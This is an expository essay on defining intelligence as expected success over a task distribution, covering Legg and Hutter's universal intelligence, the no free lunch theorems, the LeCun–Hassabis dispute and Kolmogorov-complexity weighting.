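# Intelligence as success across a distribution of tasks

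## What it means to define intelligence by success at sampled tasks

Under a success-based definition of intelligence, a person, animal or computer program is intelligent to the degree that it succeeds at tasks drawn from some large set. Such definitions appeal to researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), who have to compare machines that work in very different ways and cannot borrow an agreed definition from psychology. When Sternberg and Detterman asked two dozen experts on human intelligence for a definition in 1986, they got two dozen different ones, as Gignac and Szodorai (2024) recount in *Defining intelligence*.

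The best-known version comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which the computer scientists Legg and Hutter looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common. The definitions involve an individual dealing with something outside itself and some notion of success, which implies a goal. They also emphasize learning and adapting, which only makes sense if the individual cannot know in advance what it will encounter. Legg and Hutter summed this up as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it.

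That sentence is still informal, so nobody could use it to work out whether a given chess program is more intelligent than a given dog. Getting a number from it takes a few more definitions.

### From one task to an average

A task is a situation together with a rule that scores what a system does in it, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Chess against a particular opponent becomes a task once somebody lays down that a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Luck plays a part, so a system's score on a task means its average over many attempts. A task distribution is a set of tasks with a probability, or weight, for each, and the weights add up to 1. Expected success is the average score on tasks drawn from that distribution. If $s(x,t)$ is the score of system $x$ on task $t$, and $w(t)$ is the weight of the task, then

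$$\text{expected success of } x = \sum_t w(t)\, s(x,t).$$

This quantity is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by the weight of its task. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define the same quantity in *On the Measure of a Model* and call it "generality".

Suppose there are only three tasks and two systems, A and B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Conversation | 0.2 | 0.8 |
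| Expected success, equal weights | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Expected success, weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.73 |

With equal weights, A is the more intelligent system. If conversation has a weight of 0.8, B is more intelligent by a wide margin, although neither system has changed. If arithmetic and chess split the remaining weight evenly, B overtakes A once conversation carries more than 3/7 of the weight, or about 43%, compared with 33% under equal weighting. However, if A had scored 0.85 at conversation, no choice of weights could have put B ahead.

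The word "expected" matters too, because a sensible choice can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is answering "Yes" every time, but on that note the questioner shoots anyone who does. A very dim player who has not noticed the pattern may say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing what one would expect to work, even if it fails. Averaging over many tasks gives the sensible player the higher score, but only if most of the weight is on tasks that do not punish the sensible answer. If most of it were on games like this one, the dim player would be rated more intelligent.

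Legg and Hutter speak of environments and goals, where the definitions above have tasks. They build the goal into the environment because fixing it inside the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require the agent to understand language, which would exclude dogs. The environment sends the agent observations and a reward, a number for how good its current situation is. The agent's one standing aim is to collect reward, as with an animal trained with treats. In their example, a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, guessing 1 wins half the rounds, and guessing either 0 or 2 wins a quarter of them. With biased coins another guess may be better, and the player has to find that out from the results.

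An environment in this sense therefore contains its scoring rule, which makes it a task. *AGI safety from first principles*, by the AI researcher Ngo, restates the definition as doing well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and in 2021 Ngo defended the restatement for this reason. He added that the agent's body also belongs to the environment. The agent only sends instructions to the body, and muscle does not count as intelligence.

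### The four choices

Applying such a definition requires deciding which tasks to include, how much weight to give each one, what counts as success, and how much time and other resources the system gets. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, includes all four in a formal definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that is general in roughly the way humans are. On this account, the claim that a system "is an AGI" is undefined rather than false if it doesn't specify a task distribution. The proof takes one task that the system does well and one that it does badly. The system qualifies if all the weight is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second.

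Majumdar also holds that arbitrarily small changes of distribution can overturn the verdict, but the proof works only for changes larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. Shifting 1% of the weight from some tasks to others changes expected success by at most 0.01. The choice of distribution still matters when people disagree widely about the weights, or when two systems have similar expected success.

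Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, with one restriction on the total reward. *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) uses a much narrower set of tasks, Sudoku-like puzzles on six-by-six grids, each governed by a few extra rules from a pool of 49. Even within this set, the score depends heavily on which puzzles are selected. A model that received the rules as symbolic descriptions solved 99% of puzzles that combined familiar rules in new ways. On puzzles with an unseen rule, whose components had never occurred together in training, it did worse than a model given no information about the rules.

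Between these extremes, most people choose tasks based on human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes its tasks from the tests that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that the word "cognitive" excludes physical tasks such as walking. Gignac and Szodorai point out that the common textbook phrase "tasks that typically require human intelligence" is circular, since it leaves human intelligence undefined. Elaine Rich defines AI as the study of making computers do things that people currently do better. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) notes that this makes the subject depend on when the definition is applied, since chess no longer counts once machines win at it.

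Weights are harder to separate from the choice of tasks than they look. If we split "conversation" into small talk, negotiation and teaching, with A scoring 0.2 and B scoring 0.8 on each, and weight all five tasks equally, B now leads by 0.66 to 0.48. This change comes only from drawing the boundaries between tasks differently. Legg and Hutter cannot use equal weights because their set of environments is infinite, and they give simpler environments more weight. *The Turing Ratio* (2003), an early statement of the view that doing well at a broad range of tasks is an empirical definition of intelligence, proposes weighting tasks by how frequent and important they are. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, allows any prior distribution over goals and environments, to account for the fact that humans and practical machines specialise to some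 degree.

Defining intelligence this way also requires rules for scoring the tasks, which are easy to write for arithmetic but not for conversation. *On the Definition of Intelligence* argues more generally that Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition becomes unclear wherever intelligent behaviour has no well-defined goal or reward. A bad scoring rule also gives silly results. Legg and Hutter remark that if leaving many offspring counted as success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

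The timing of rewards also matters. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the first has 90 points and the second 36, but they draw level at round 640 and the explorer leads from then on. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter avoid setting a general rule for this by requiring that the rewards in any one environment never add up to more than 1, so each environment has its own weighting of early and late rewards. The balance between the two therefore depends on which tasks are chosen.

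The scores can be combined by averaging them or by counting how many tasks each system passes. If passes are counted, the choice of pass mark can reverse the ranking. At 0.6, A passes two of the three tasks and B passes one, but at 0.3, A still passes two and B passes all three. Systems can also be ranked by their worst score, which favours B by 0.4 to 0.2. Majumdar rejects this last method with good reason, because adding a single task on which a system scores zero would reduce its rating to zero, however well it does elsewhere.

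The sharpest of the four disagreements is over whether a definition of intelligence should include limits on resources. Newell and Simon, Kurzweil and Wang all included limits of speed, time or resources in theirs. Legg and Hutter call this addition either superfluous or wrong. If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition need not mention them. If some new kind of computing removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting, enormously powerful machines were intelligent. Nobody would rate a rat with human-level abilities above a human just because its brain is smaller.

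The rat is a good argument against dividing success by the resources used, which Goertzel proposes in one of two measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization", which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) adopts as its account of general intelligence, suggests a similar division. But the rat is not an argument against a cap, such as Majumdar's budget, which limits computation, memory, number of attempts, clock time and use of tools. Legg and Hutter themselves observe that a system might eventually solve a hard problem by trying a vast number of solutions, without much intelligence. Their measure penalises a system that needs many rounds of trial and error, but not one that computes for a billion years between two moves. A cap seems hard to avoid in a definition meant to compare systems that anyone could build.

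### What the definition is for

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence this way because they wanted a single measure for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. Ordinary intelligence tests cannot provide one, partly because an IQ score only places a person within a group of other people. A test designed for one kind of animal can also easily misjudge another. Rats, for example, learn some relationships far more readily by smell than by other senses. A definition that mentions only situations and scores can at least be stated for humans, other animals and machines, even if choosing fair tasks for them remains difficult.

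The definition also does not specify how a system works internally. Legg and Hutter say that if an agent performs well across a wide range of environments, they do not care what it looks like inside. To them, reasoning, planning and abstract thought matter because they produce success, and other capacities, including some that humans lack, might produce it too. Dhar and colleagues likewise argue that evaluation does not need a hidden trait called intelligence. They imagine three engineers designing robots for handball, badminton and polo. In their story, one engineer builds around a general "athletic intelligence" and gets stuck, because no single hidden quantity can serve all three sports. But the failure is their assumption, and only measurement can settle whether one underlying ability serves several tasks.

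Definitions by mechanism instead specify what must happen inside the system, such as planning or forming abstractions. The standard argument for them uses the example of a machine that answers every question from an enormous look-up table. The table would be too large to build, but it is logically possible, and the machine would count as intelligent under a purely success-based definition. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle similarly argued that a machine could appear intelligent without being so. Gignac and Szodorai raise a related objection, that Legg and Hutter require neither that the goals be new to the system nor that any particular process achieve them, so practised expertise can pass for intelligence.

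A subtler objection came up in the 2021 discussion of Ngo's essay. If intelligence is success across environments, then by definition more intelligence can never be worse for a system overall. The commenter Linch wanted to leave that as an empirical question, and gave the example of an agent that does better because others can see it is dim and therefore trust it. Ngo agreed that an account in terms of cognitive processes would be more valuable, but nobody had one to offer. A year later, on the podcast AXRP, Ngo still described AGI as AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks because it has "this thing called general intelligence", and said that people do not understand what that thing is (AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022)). As long as they don't, defining intelligence as success is practical because people can measure success without a theory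 of minds.

The other rival is resemblance to humans. In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) extends the idea to any two agents. One agent acts as judge and meets, with equal probability, either a fresh copy of itself or the other agent imitating it, and has to say which. Such a test puts all the weight of the task distribution on imitation, which is a poor choice for measuring intelligence. To pass as human, a machine has to hide its speed at arithmetic and fake typing errors. Legg and Hutter cite a judge who took a human for a machine because no human, the judge thought, would know so much about Shakespeare. The result also depends on who is judging. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) argues that a failure to tell machine from human may reflect the judge's limits rather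 than any equivalence between the two.

### What A and B leave open

If the choice of weights decides whether A or B is more intelligent, we should look for a choice that isn't arbitrary. Candidates include weighting every possible task equally, favouring simple tasks, and favouring tasks that people care about, but these might rank A and B differently.

The scores also measure only what the two systems can do now. Suppose A reached 0.2 at conversation after an afternoon's practice and B needed ten years to reach 0.8. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, and by that definition A might be more intelligent.

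It may also be a mistake to want a single score. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can have the same average while one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* doubts that intelligence is a single linear quantity, and argues that failure at a seemingly obvious task does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. A's 0.2 at conversation could be that kind of failure, or it could be evidence that A was never very intelligent. The answer depends partly on the empirical question of whether systems that do well at arithmetic and chess usually do well at conversation too. If they do, A is an exception, and most reasonable weightings will give much the same ranking. If they don't, people who weight the tasks differently will keep ranking A and B differently without either side being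 wrong.

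## Counting every possible task equally

When every possible task has the same weight, A, B and a coin flip all get the same score. Equal weighting looks like the least arbitrary choice because nobody has to decide which tasks matter.

They tie because of the no free lunch theorem, the result that all learning or search methods do equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. Wolpert (1996) proved a version for learning in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely speaking, for any two methods, the first does better on as many problems as the second does. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a version for search, where a method tries candidates one after another to find a good one, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

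### Eight functions

A small example shows the idea. There are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points, and each function is a task. A learner sees the values at the first two points and guesses the value at the third, scoring 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one.

The learner can see 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. A rule fixes a guess for each of these, so there are sixteen possible rules. Each observation fits exactly two of the eight functions, one with a 0 at the third point and one with a 1. The rule makes the same guess for both, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. There are four such pairs of functions, so every rule is right on exactly four of the eight.

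Consider the rule "if the two seen values agree, guess the same; otherwise guess 0".

| Function (values at the three points) | Guess for the third | Right? | Equal weights | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | no | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | yes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | no | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | no | 1/8 | 1/12 |
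| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | no | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | yes | 1/8 | 1/4 |

With equal weights, this rule succeeds half the time, like the other fifteen rules. The second weighting gives each constant function 1/4 and the other six 1/12 each. The rows marked "yes" now add up to 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3, so the rule succeeds two times in three. Two equal values are now evidence that the third will match, because the constant function that fits them has three times the weight of the other function that fits them. A rule that guesses the opposite when the values agree and 0 otherwise succeeds only one time in three.

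Unequal weights don't automatically favour the sensible rule. If the constant functions have weight 1/20 each and the other six have 3/20 each, the contrary rule beats it by 0.6 to 0.4. If 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1 have weight 1/2 each and the rest have none, all sixteen rules again score one half. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) makes the same point about real problems. A method's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems, so showing that the distribution is uneven does not by itself show which method to use.

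### What the theorem assumes

The proof works for any finite number of cases. Suppose there are $n$ cases, each with the label 0 or 1, and a learner $L$ has seen the labels of some of them but not all. Then

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_f \text{score}(L,f) = \frac{1}{2},$$

where the sum runs over all $2^n$ ways of labelling the cases and the score is the share of unseen cases that $L$ gets right. Of the labellings that fit what $L$ has seen, half put a 1 on any given unseen case and half put a 0, so no guess can do better than one half.

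The restriction to unseen cases matters. If learners in the small example also had to report the two values they had already seen, one with a good memory would average 2.5 right answers out of 3, and one that forgot everything would average 1.5. Under a success-based definition with equal weights, systems could therefore still score differently because of their memory, but not because of anything we would normally call intelligence.

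The scoring rule also matters. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) note in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that the theorem may fail if guesses can be partly right. Suppose the learner may answer 0.5 and the penalty is the square of the answer's distance from the truth. Answering 0.5 always gives a penalty of 0.25, whereas answering 0 or 1 gives an average penalty of 0.5. A learner that always answers 0.5 therefore does better, even though it has learned nothing from the data.

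For search, Wolpert and Macready assume a finite set of candidates and a finite set of values they can have. They compare methods after each has evaluated the same number of distinct candidates, however long it took to choose them. Someone looking for the highest point might always step to the highest neighbouring point, or always to the lowest. Both strategies do equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of heights to places.

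Most of those assignments look nothing like a landscape. If we divided a map of the Alps into square metres and shuffled the heights, a walker could no longer use the height of one spot to predict the height of the next. Search methods are guaranteed to perform equally well on average over an equally weighted set of problems only if every such shuffle produces another problem in the set. *No Free Lunch Theorems*, an online collection of results, includes a proof by Igel and Toussaint that sets with this property are a negligible share of all possible sets of problems. They also argue that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to have this property.

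Equal weighting is therefore a strong assumption about the world. After a million sunrises, someone who gave every possible history the same weight would still put the chance of another at one half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described this as a universe "in which learning is impossible". It is not very interesting that all learners perform equally well in such a universe.

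Wolpert does not claim that the world is like this. He wants to show that any preference between methods rests on an assumption, even a preference nobody would think to question. In one of his examples, two scientists each test their candidate methods on data they had set aside. One then uses the method that did best, which is standard practice, and the other uses the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist does as well as the first.

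Wolpert has also defended equal weighting as more than a tool. In 1996 he argued that anyone who prefers an uneven weighting has to say which one, and that if we average over all possible weightings, the methods again perform equally well. In the small case, the weightings that favour the contrary rule balance those that favour the sensible one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over weightings requires choosing how to weight them, which raises the same question again. They think it was up to Wolpert to justify the uniform distribution, and that he hasn't.

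Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right about this, but a definition of intelligence doesn't depend on settling the dispute. Wolpert is asking what justifies expecting unseen cases to resemble seen ones, which is David Hume's problem of induction. A definition only needs a task distribution. If most of the weight is on tasks with regularities, systems that exploit those regularities will count as more intelligent, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Hernández-Orallo (2019) contrasts the two approaches in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*. General intelligence is impossible if every output of a problem is equally likely, but it makes sense if tasks are programs, because infinitely many programs can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter take the second approach when they favour simpler environments, though this is also an assumption, as Wolpert would point out.

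A weaker result holds however the tasks are weighted. Any method that learns from data alone will do badly in some situation where another method does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer this as the lesson worth keeping. It is close to what many people mean when they cite the theorem to show that no single model can be the best at everything. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) argues that Wolpert's theorem instead shows that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions. The difference matters because a model that isn't the best at everything can still be very good at nearly everything anyone will ever meet.

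### LeCun and Hassabis

Chollet used the theorem in a 2017 essay to argue against an intelligence explosion. It came up again in December 2025, in a public argument about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, had called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, 2025).

LeCun said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is specialised. Humans are bad at chess and Go because they lack the speed and memory to explore many possible continuations. Computers were already good at calculus decades ago, while robots still could not do what any cat can. If humans only seem general to themselves, the term "general intelligence" does not describe human intelligence.

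Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the practical side of the no free lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the distribution it is learning. But he held that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. He also found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the 747.

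So the two do not disagree about the theorem. They disagree about whether a system that has to specialise can still be general.

Hernández-Orallo defines a general agent as one with similar success across a wide range of tasks. To show that humans are specialised in this sense, LeCun would need to show that they do far better on some tasks than on others, by a measure that makes the tasks comparable. Losing to a machine at chess shows only that humans are not the best at chess, and an agent could be second-best at every task without being specialised. LeCun's contrast between chess and what a cat can do suggests that human performance is uneven, but it doesn't establish how wide a range of tasks humans do well.

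The appeal to Turing machines is weaker than it sounds. Apart from its finite memory, a laptop with no software could be programmed to compute anything computable, but it fails almost every task. It could run a strong chess program, but it doesn't have one and can't write one.

Hassabis spoke of learning as well as computing, which is a bolder claim. Unlimited time and memory don't help the learner with three points. However long it computes from the two values it has seen, its guess at the third will be right for four of the eight functions. More data would help, but the only data left is the third value itself, which is what it has to guess.

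With endless sequences of 0s and 1s, even unlimited data isn't always enough. For any program that predicts the next digit from the digits so far, we can build a sequence by always writing down the opposite of what it predicts. This sequence is computable, because the program is, but the program gets every digit wrong. A second program that contains the first and reverses its answers gets every digit right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe related results by Gordon Belot. For each of several kinds of computable predictor and standards of success, any predictor has an "evil twin" that does well only where the original predictor doesn't. There is also always another predictor that does well wherever the original does and in some other cases too. Read literally, then, Hassabis's claim about learning is false for any fixed program. Belot's second result is more favorable to his claim, because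 it means that some learners are more general than others, even though none is the most general.

A modest version of the Turing machine argument still holds. A person can carry out a rule that someone explains to them, given enough paper and patience. In practice, though, how general a system is depends on what it can work out for itself in the time it has.

The invention of chess and aeroplanes is better evidence because it shows what people with ordinary limits have done. LeCun could answer that humans invent games they are able to play and notice problems they are able to think about. That is probably true of chess, but it is less convincing for physics, because the orbits of the planets don't depend on what human brains can understand. Some parts of physics may be beyond us, and we might not know it, but we already understand physics far outside what our ancestors needed.

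### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun returned to the subject in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, written with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general, that there is no consensus on what AGI means, that the existing definitions are insufficient, and that the field should aim for something else.

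For the first position, Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about and reasoning about space. They answer that evolution made humans good at what survival required, and that the range only looks wide because we measure it by human standards. The other reason is that a human can train for almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Their counterexample is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time and so represents the best that human training can do. Since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than Carlsen, they conclude that he is "not objectively good at chess", only good by human standards.

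Carlsen's expected success is close to 1 if his opponents are drawn from all humans and close to 0 if they are the best programs. Neither figure is the objective one. If being good at chess meant beating the best player there is, today's programs would stop being good at it as soon as a better one appeared. The example shows that success depends on the task distribution, but it doesn't show that human ability is narrow.

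Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis with a counting argument. They argue that there are so many possible functions that humans, with limited memory, time and attention, can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of them. This is certainly true. A picture of 20 by 20 black or white dots can take $2^{400}$ forms, and there are $2^{2^{400}}$ ways to sort those pictures into two classes. A machine with $N$ bits of memory for its program can implement at most $2^N$ of them. To have a program for each, it would need $2^{400}$ bits, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But by this argument every physically possible system is specialised, so we cannot use it to judge whether humans are more specialised than they might have been. Nearly all of those ways of sorting pictures also follow no pattern, so the only way to know the answer for a picture is to look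 it up, and failing at such tasks is not a sign of limited intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues then set three criteria for a useful definition of AGI. The goal must be feasible, the definition must be consistent (if it claims generality, it must really be general), and there must be a way to assess progress. They find that all the well-known definitions fail. Those based on human abilities, including Hassabis's and the one in *A Definition of AGI*, are inconsistent because humans are not general. Chollet's is also inconsistent, because he calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Legg and Hutter's is not feasible, because nothing finite could perform strongly in every computable environment. They consider the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, impossible to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing.

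The charge of inconsistency depends on reading "general" as "covering everything", but people don't use the word that way elsewhere. A general practitioner, for example, doesn't treat every possible illness. The verdict on Legg and Hutter is wrong because their definition is a scale rather than a goal. It assigns a score to any agent, including very weak ones, and would work even if no agent ever got near the top.

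The argument about feasibility also relies on the no free lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues give in the popular form that no single method works best for every problem. They add their own version, that a system that spends finite energy on finitely many tasks will beat one that spreads it over infinitely many, because the second system has almost none for each task. This is a different argument, since the theorem doesn't consider energy or time, and under its equal weights a specialist does no better on average than a generalist. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states that, averaged over all distributions, no classifier beats random guessing on the test set. Specialising helps only if the weight is concentrated on some tasks, and then a system that is good at all of those tasks can also do well.

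The energy argument also depends on the assumption that effort spent on one task doesn't help with others, which is often false. For example, anyone who learns the method for adding two numbers can use it on endlessly many sums. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure and hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Whether it helps or hurts for a given set of tasks is an empirical question. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse at protein folding than a specialist, unless it has specialised parts and sends each task to the right one. That exception is a significant concession, because a system's internal organisation doesn't matter on a success-based definition. A system made of specialists that does well at everything is as general as any other.

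They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. They think the most promising route is to combine self-supervised learning, which learns from the structure of unlabelled data, with world models, which let a system simulate the consequences of its actions. They distrust language models that produce text one piece at a time, because if each piece has a chance $e$ of being wrong, a text of $n$ pieces is entirely right with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. That calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system never goes back to correct them. The definition of SAI doesn't depend on this calculation, and they say that SAI doesn't require any particular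 architecture.

SAI is a reasonable goal, but shifting from performance to adaptation does not avoid the theorem, which is already about learning. If every possible task counts equally, no system adapts better than any other. SAI avoids this result only because it is restricted to tasks that humans can do or that are useful, and the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject as inconsistent have similar restrictions.

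SAI is no easier to assess. A system that masters noughts and crosses in a second is not obviously more adaptable than one that masters surgery in a month, so learning speed means little until someone chooses the tasks. The set of tasks humans can do also keeps growing, which was the complaint against OpenAI. The sensible response in both cases is to test on a sample of tasks, which has to be drawn from a distribution.

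It is also unclear how much SAI differs from AGI. Many people would call a system general if it could learn to beat humans at anything humans do. In remarks quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun denies that there is such a thing as AGI but expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". One commenter there describes a more reasonable position close to LeCun's, that "AGI" is misleading and "human-level AI" would be a better term, and calls this a purely terminological complaint. The case for SAI as a goal seems to be little more than a complaint about terminology too, but the claim that specialists will outperform generalists is a prediction that experiments could refute.

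The largest gap in the definition is that it leaves "utility" undefined, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. They include the word to exclude an infinite number of useless tasks. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions, and consider the choice largely irrelevant to their argument. But if two systems each adapted faster than the other on half of the tasks, that choice would determine which was closer to SAI.

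## Weighting tasks by their simplicity

Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, counts success in every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight, so they never have to say which tasks are useful. One of the weightings of the eight functions also favoured simplicity, by giving more weight to the two functions that never change their value. Extending the idea to chess and conversation requires an exact definition of simplicity, and most objections to the measure concern that definition.

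### Building the formula

Formally, an environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. In the two-coin game, this rule gives the chance of winning the dollar with each guess. An agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. "Always guess 1" and "count the heads and change the guess if the coins seem biased" are both agents. Together, the two rules determine how likely every course of play is, and so how much reward the agent collects on average. This average is the value, $V_\mu^\pi$, of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$.

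The value adds up rewards over an endless series of rounds, so the sum could be infinite. Researchers usually prevent this by discounting, which means multiplying a reward by a factor such as 0.95 for every round of delay. A reward of 0.7 that is ten rounds away then counts as about 0.42, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. But for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. Five rounds are enough for noughts and crosses, for example, but not for chess. Legg and Hutter therefore rely on their cap of 1 on the total reward instead, which means that an endless coin game qualifies only if its prizes shrink as it goes on.

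They leave out environments whose probabilities no computer can calculate, because nobody could run a test in them and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. They include games of chance, since a computer can calculate the odds of a coin toss even if it can't predict the result.

Legg and Hutter want weights that reward agents, on average, for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, because they consider it part of intelligence. For example, someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will continue with 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, but then it gives 58. IQ tests count 10 as the right answer because it follows from the simpler explanation.

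This holds only on average, because in games like the one with the twenty notes, following Occam's razor leads to the fatal "Yes". But describing that game takes an extra clause about the thirteenth note, so it is more complex than the game in which "Yes" always wins, and it gets less weight.

To measure complexity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. Most irregular strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. The complexity of an environment is roughly the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. These programs run on one fixed computer, called the reference machine. Each bit has two possible values, so each additional bit halves the weight:

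$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

$\Upsilon$ is the agent's universal intelligence. It equals expected success with $2^{-K}$ as the weight, except that these weights add up to less than 1. This lowers every agent's score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Weights that reward the use of Occam's razor have to follow an environment's complexity, although weighting by difficulty might seem more natural. This is because Occam's razor compares explanations of the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect the reward. An environment is difficult if even the simplest good strategy for it is complex, so a complex environment can still be easy. Legg and Hutter give the example of a very complex environment, full of intricate connections between actions and observations, that is as easy as possible because it pays the maximum reward whatever the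 agent does.

### Deep Blue and the table-learner

Deep Blue was the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. The learner takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It picks up simple regularities in many environments, while Deep Blue misses even trivial ones. They conclude that the table-learner has the higher universal intelligence.

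Nobody has calculated either score, so this is an argument about which should be higher. The argument depends on chess having a small weight, which seems reasonable for a game with so many rules.

The table-learner is easy to improve on. In one environment, the agent can go up or down and earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The table-learner fails because its table doesn't include its own last action, but a version that remembers two rounds succeeds. In another environment, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting earns a little, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down in the next round earns a lot. Even though rewards halve every round, climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that looks only at the next reward stays at the bottom, but one that looks two rounds ahead climbs.

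AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined before the measure existed, has the highest possible $\Upsilon$ because it maximises exactly the average that $\Upsilon$ measures. AIXI, which no computer could run, weights every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

Legg and Hutter are less sure how humans would score. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain specialises in processing input from human senses. Legg and Hutter suspect that some learning algorithms might score almost as well as people.

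### Attempts to build a test

No program can calculate $K$ in general. If we find a 50-bit program for an environment, we know its complexity is at most 50 bits. To show it is exactly 50, we would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that are still running and may never stop.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they had defined it by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't help us compare the intelligence of actual systems, such as a chess program and a dog.

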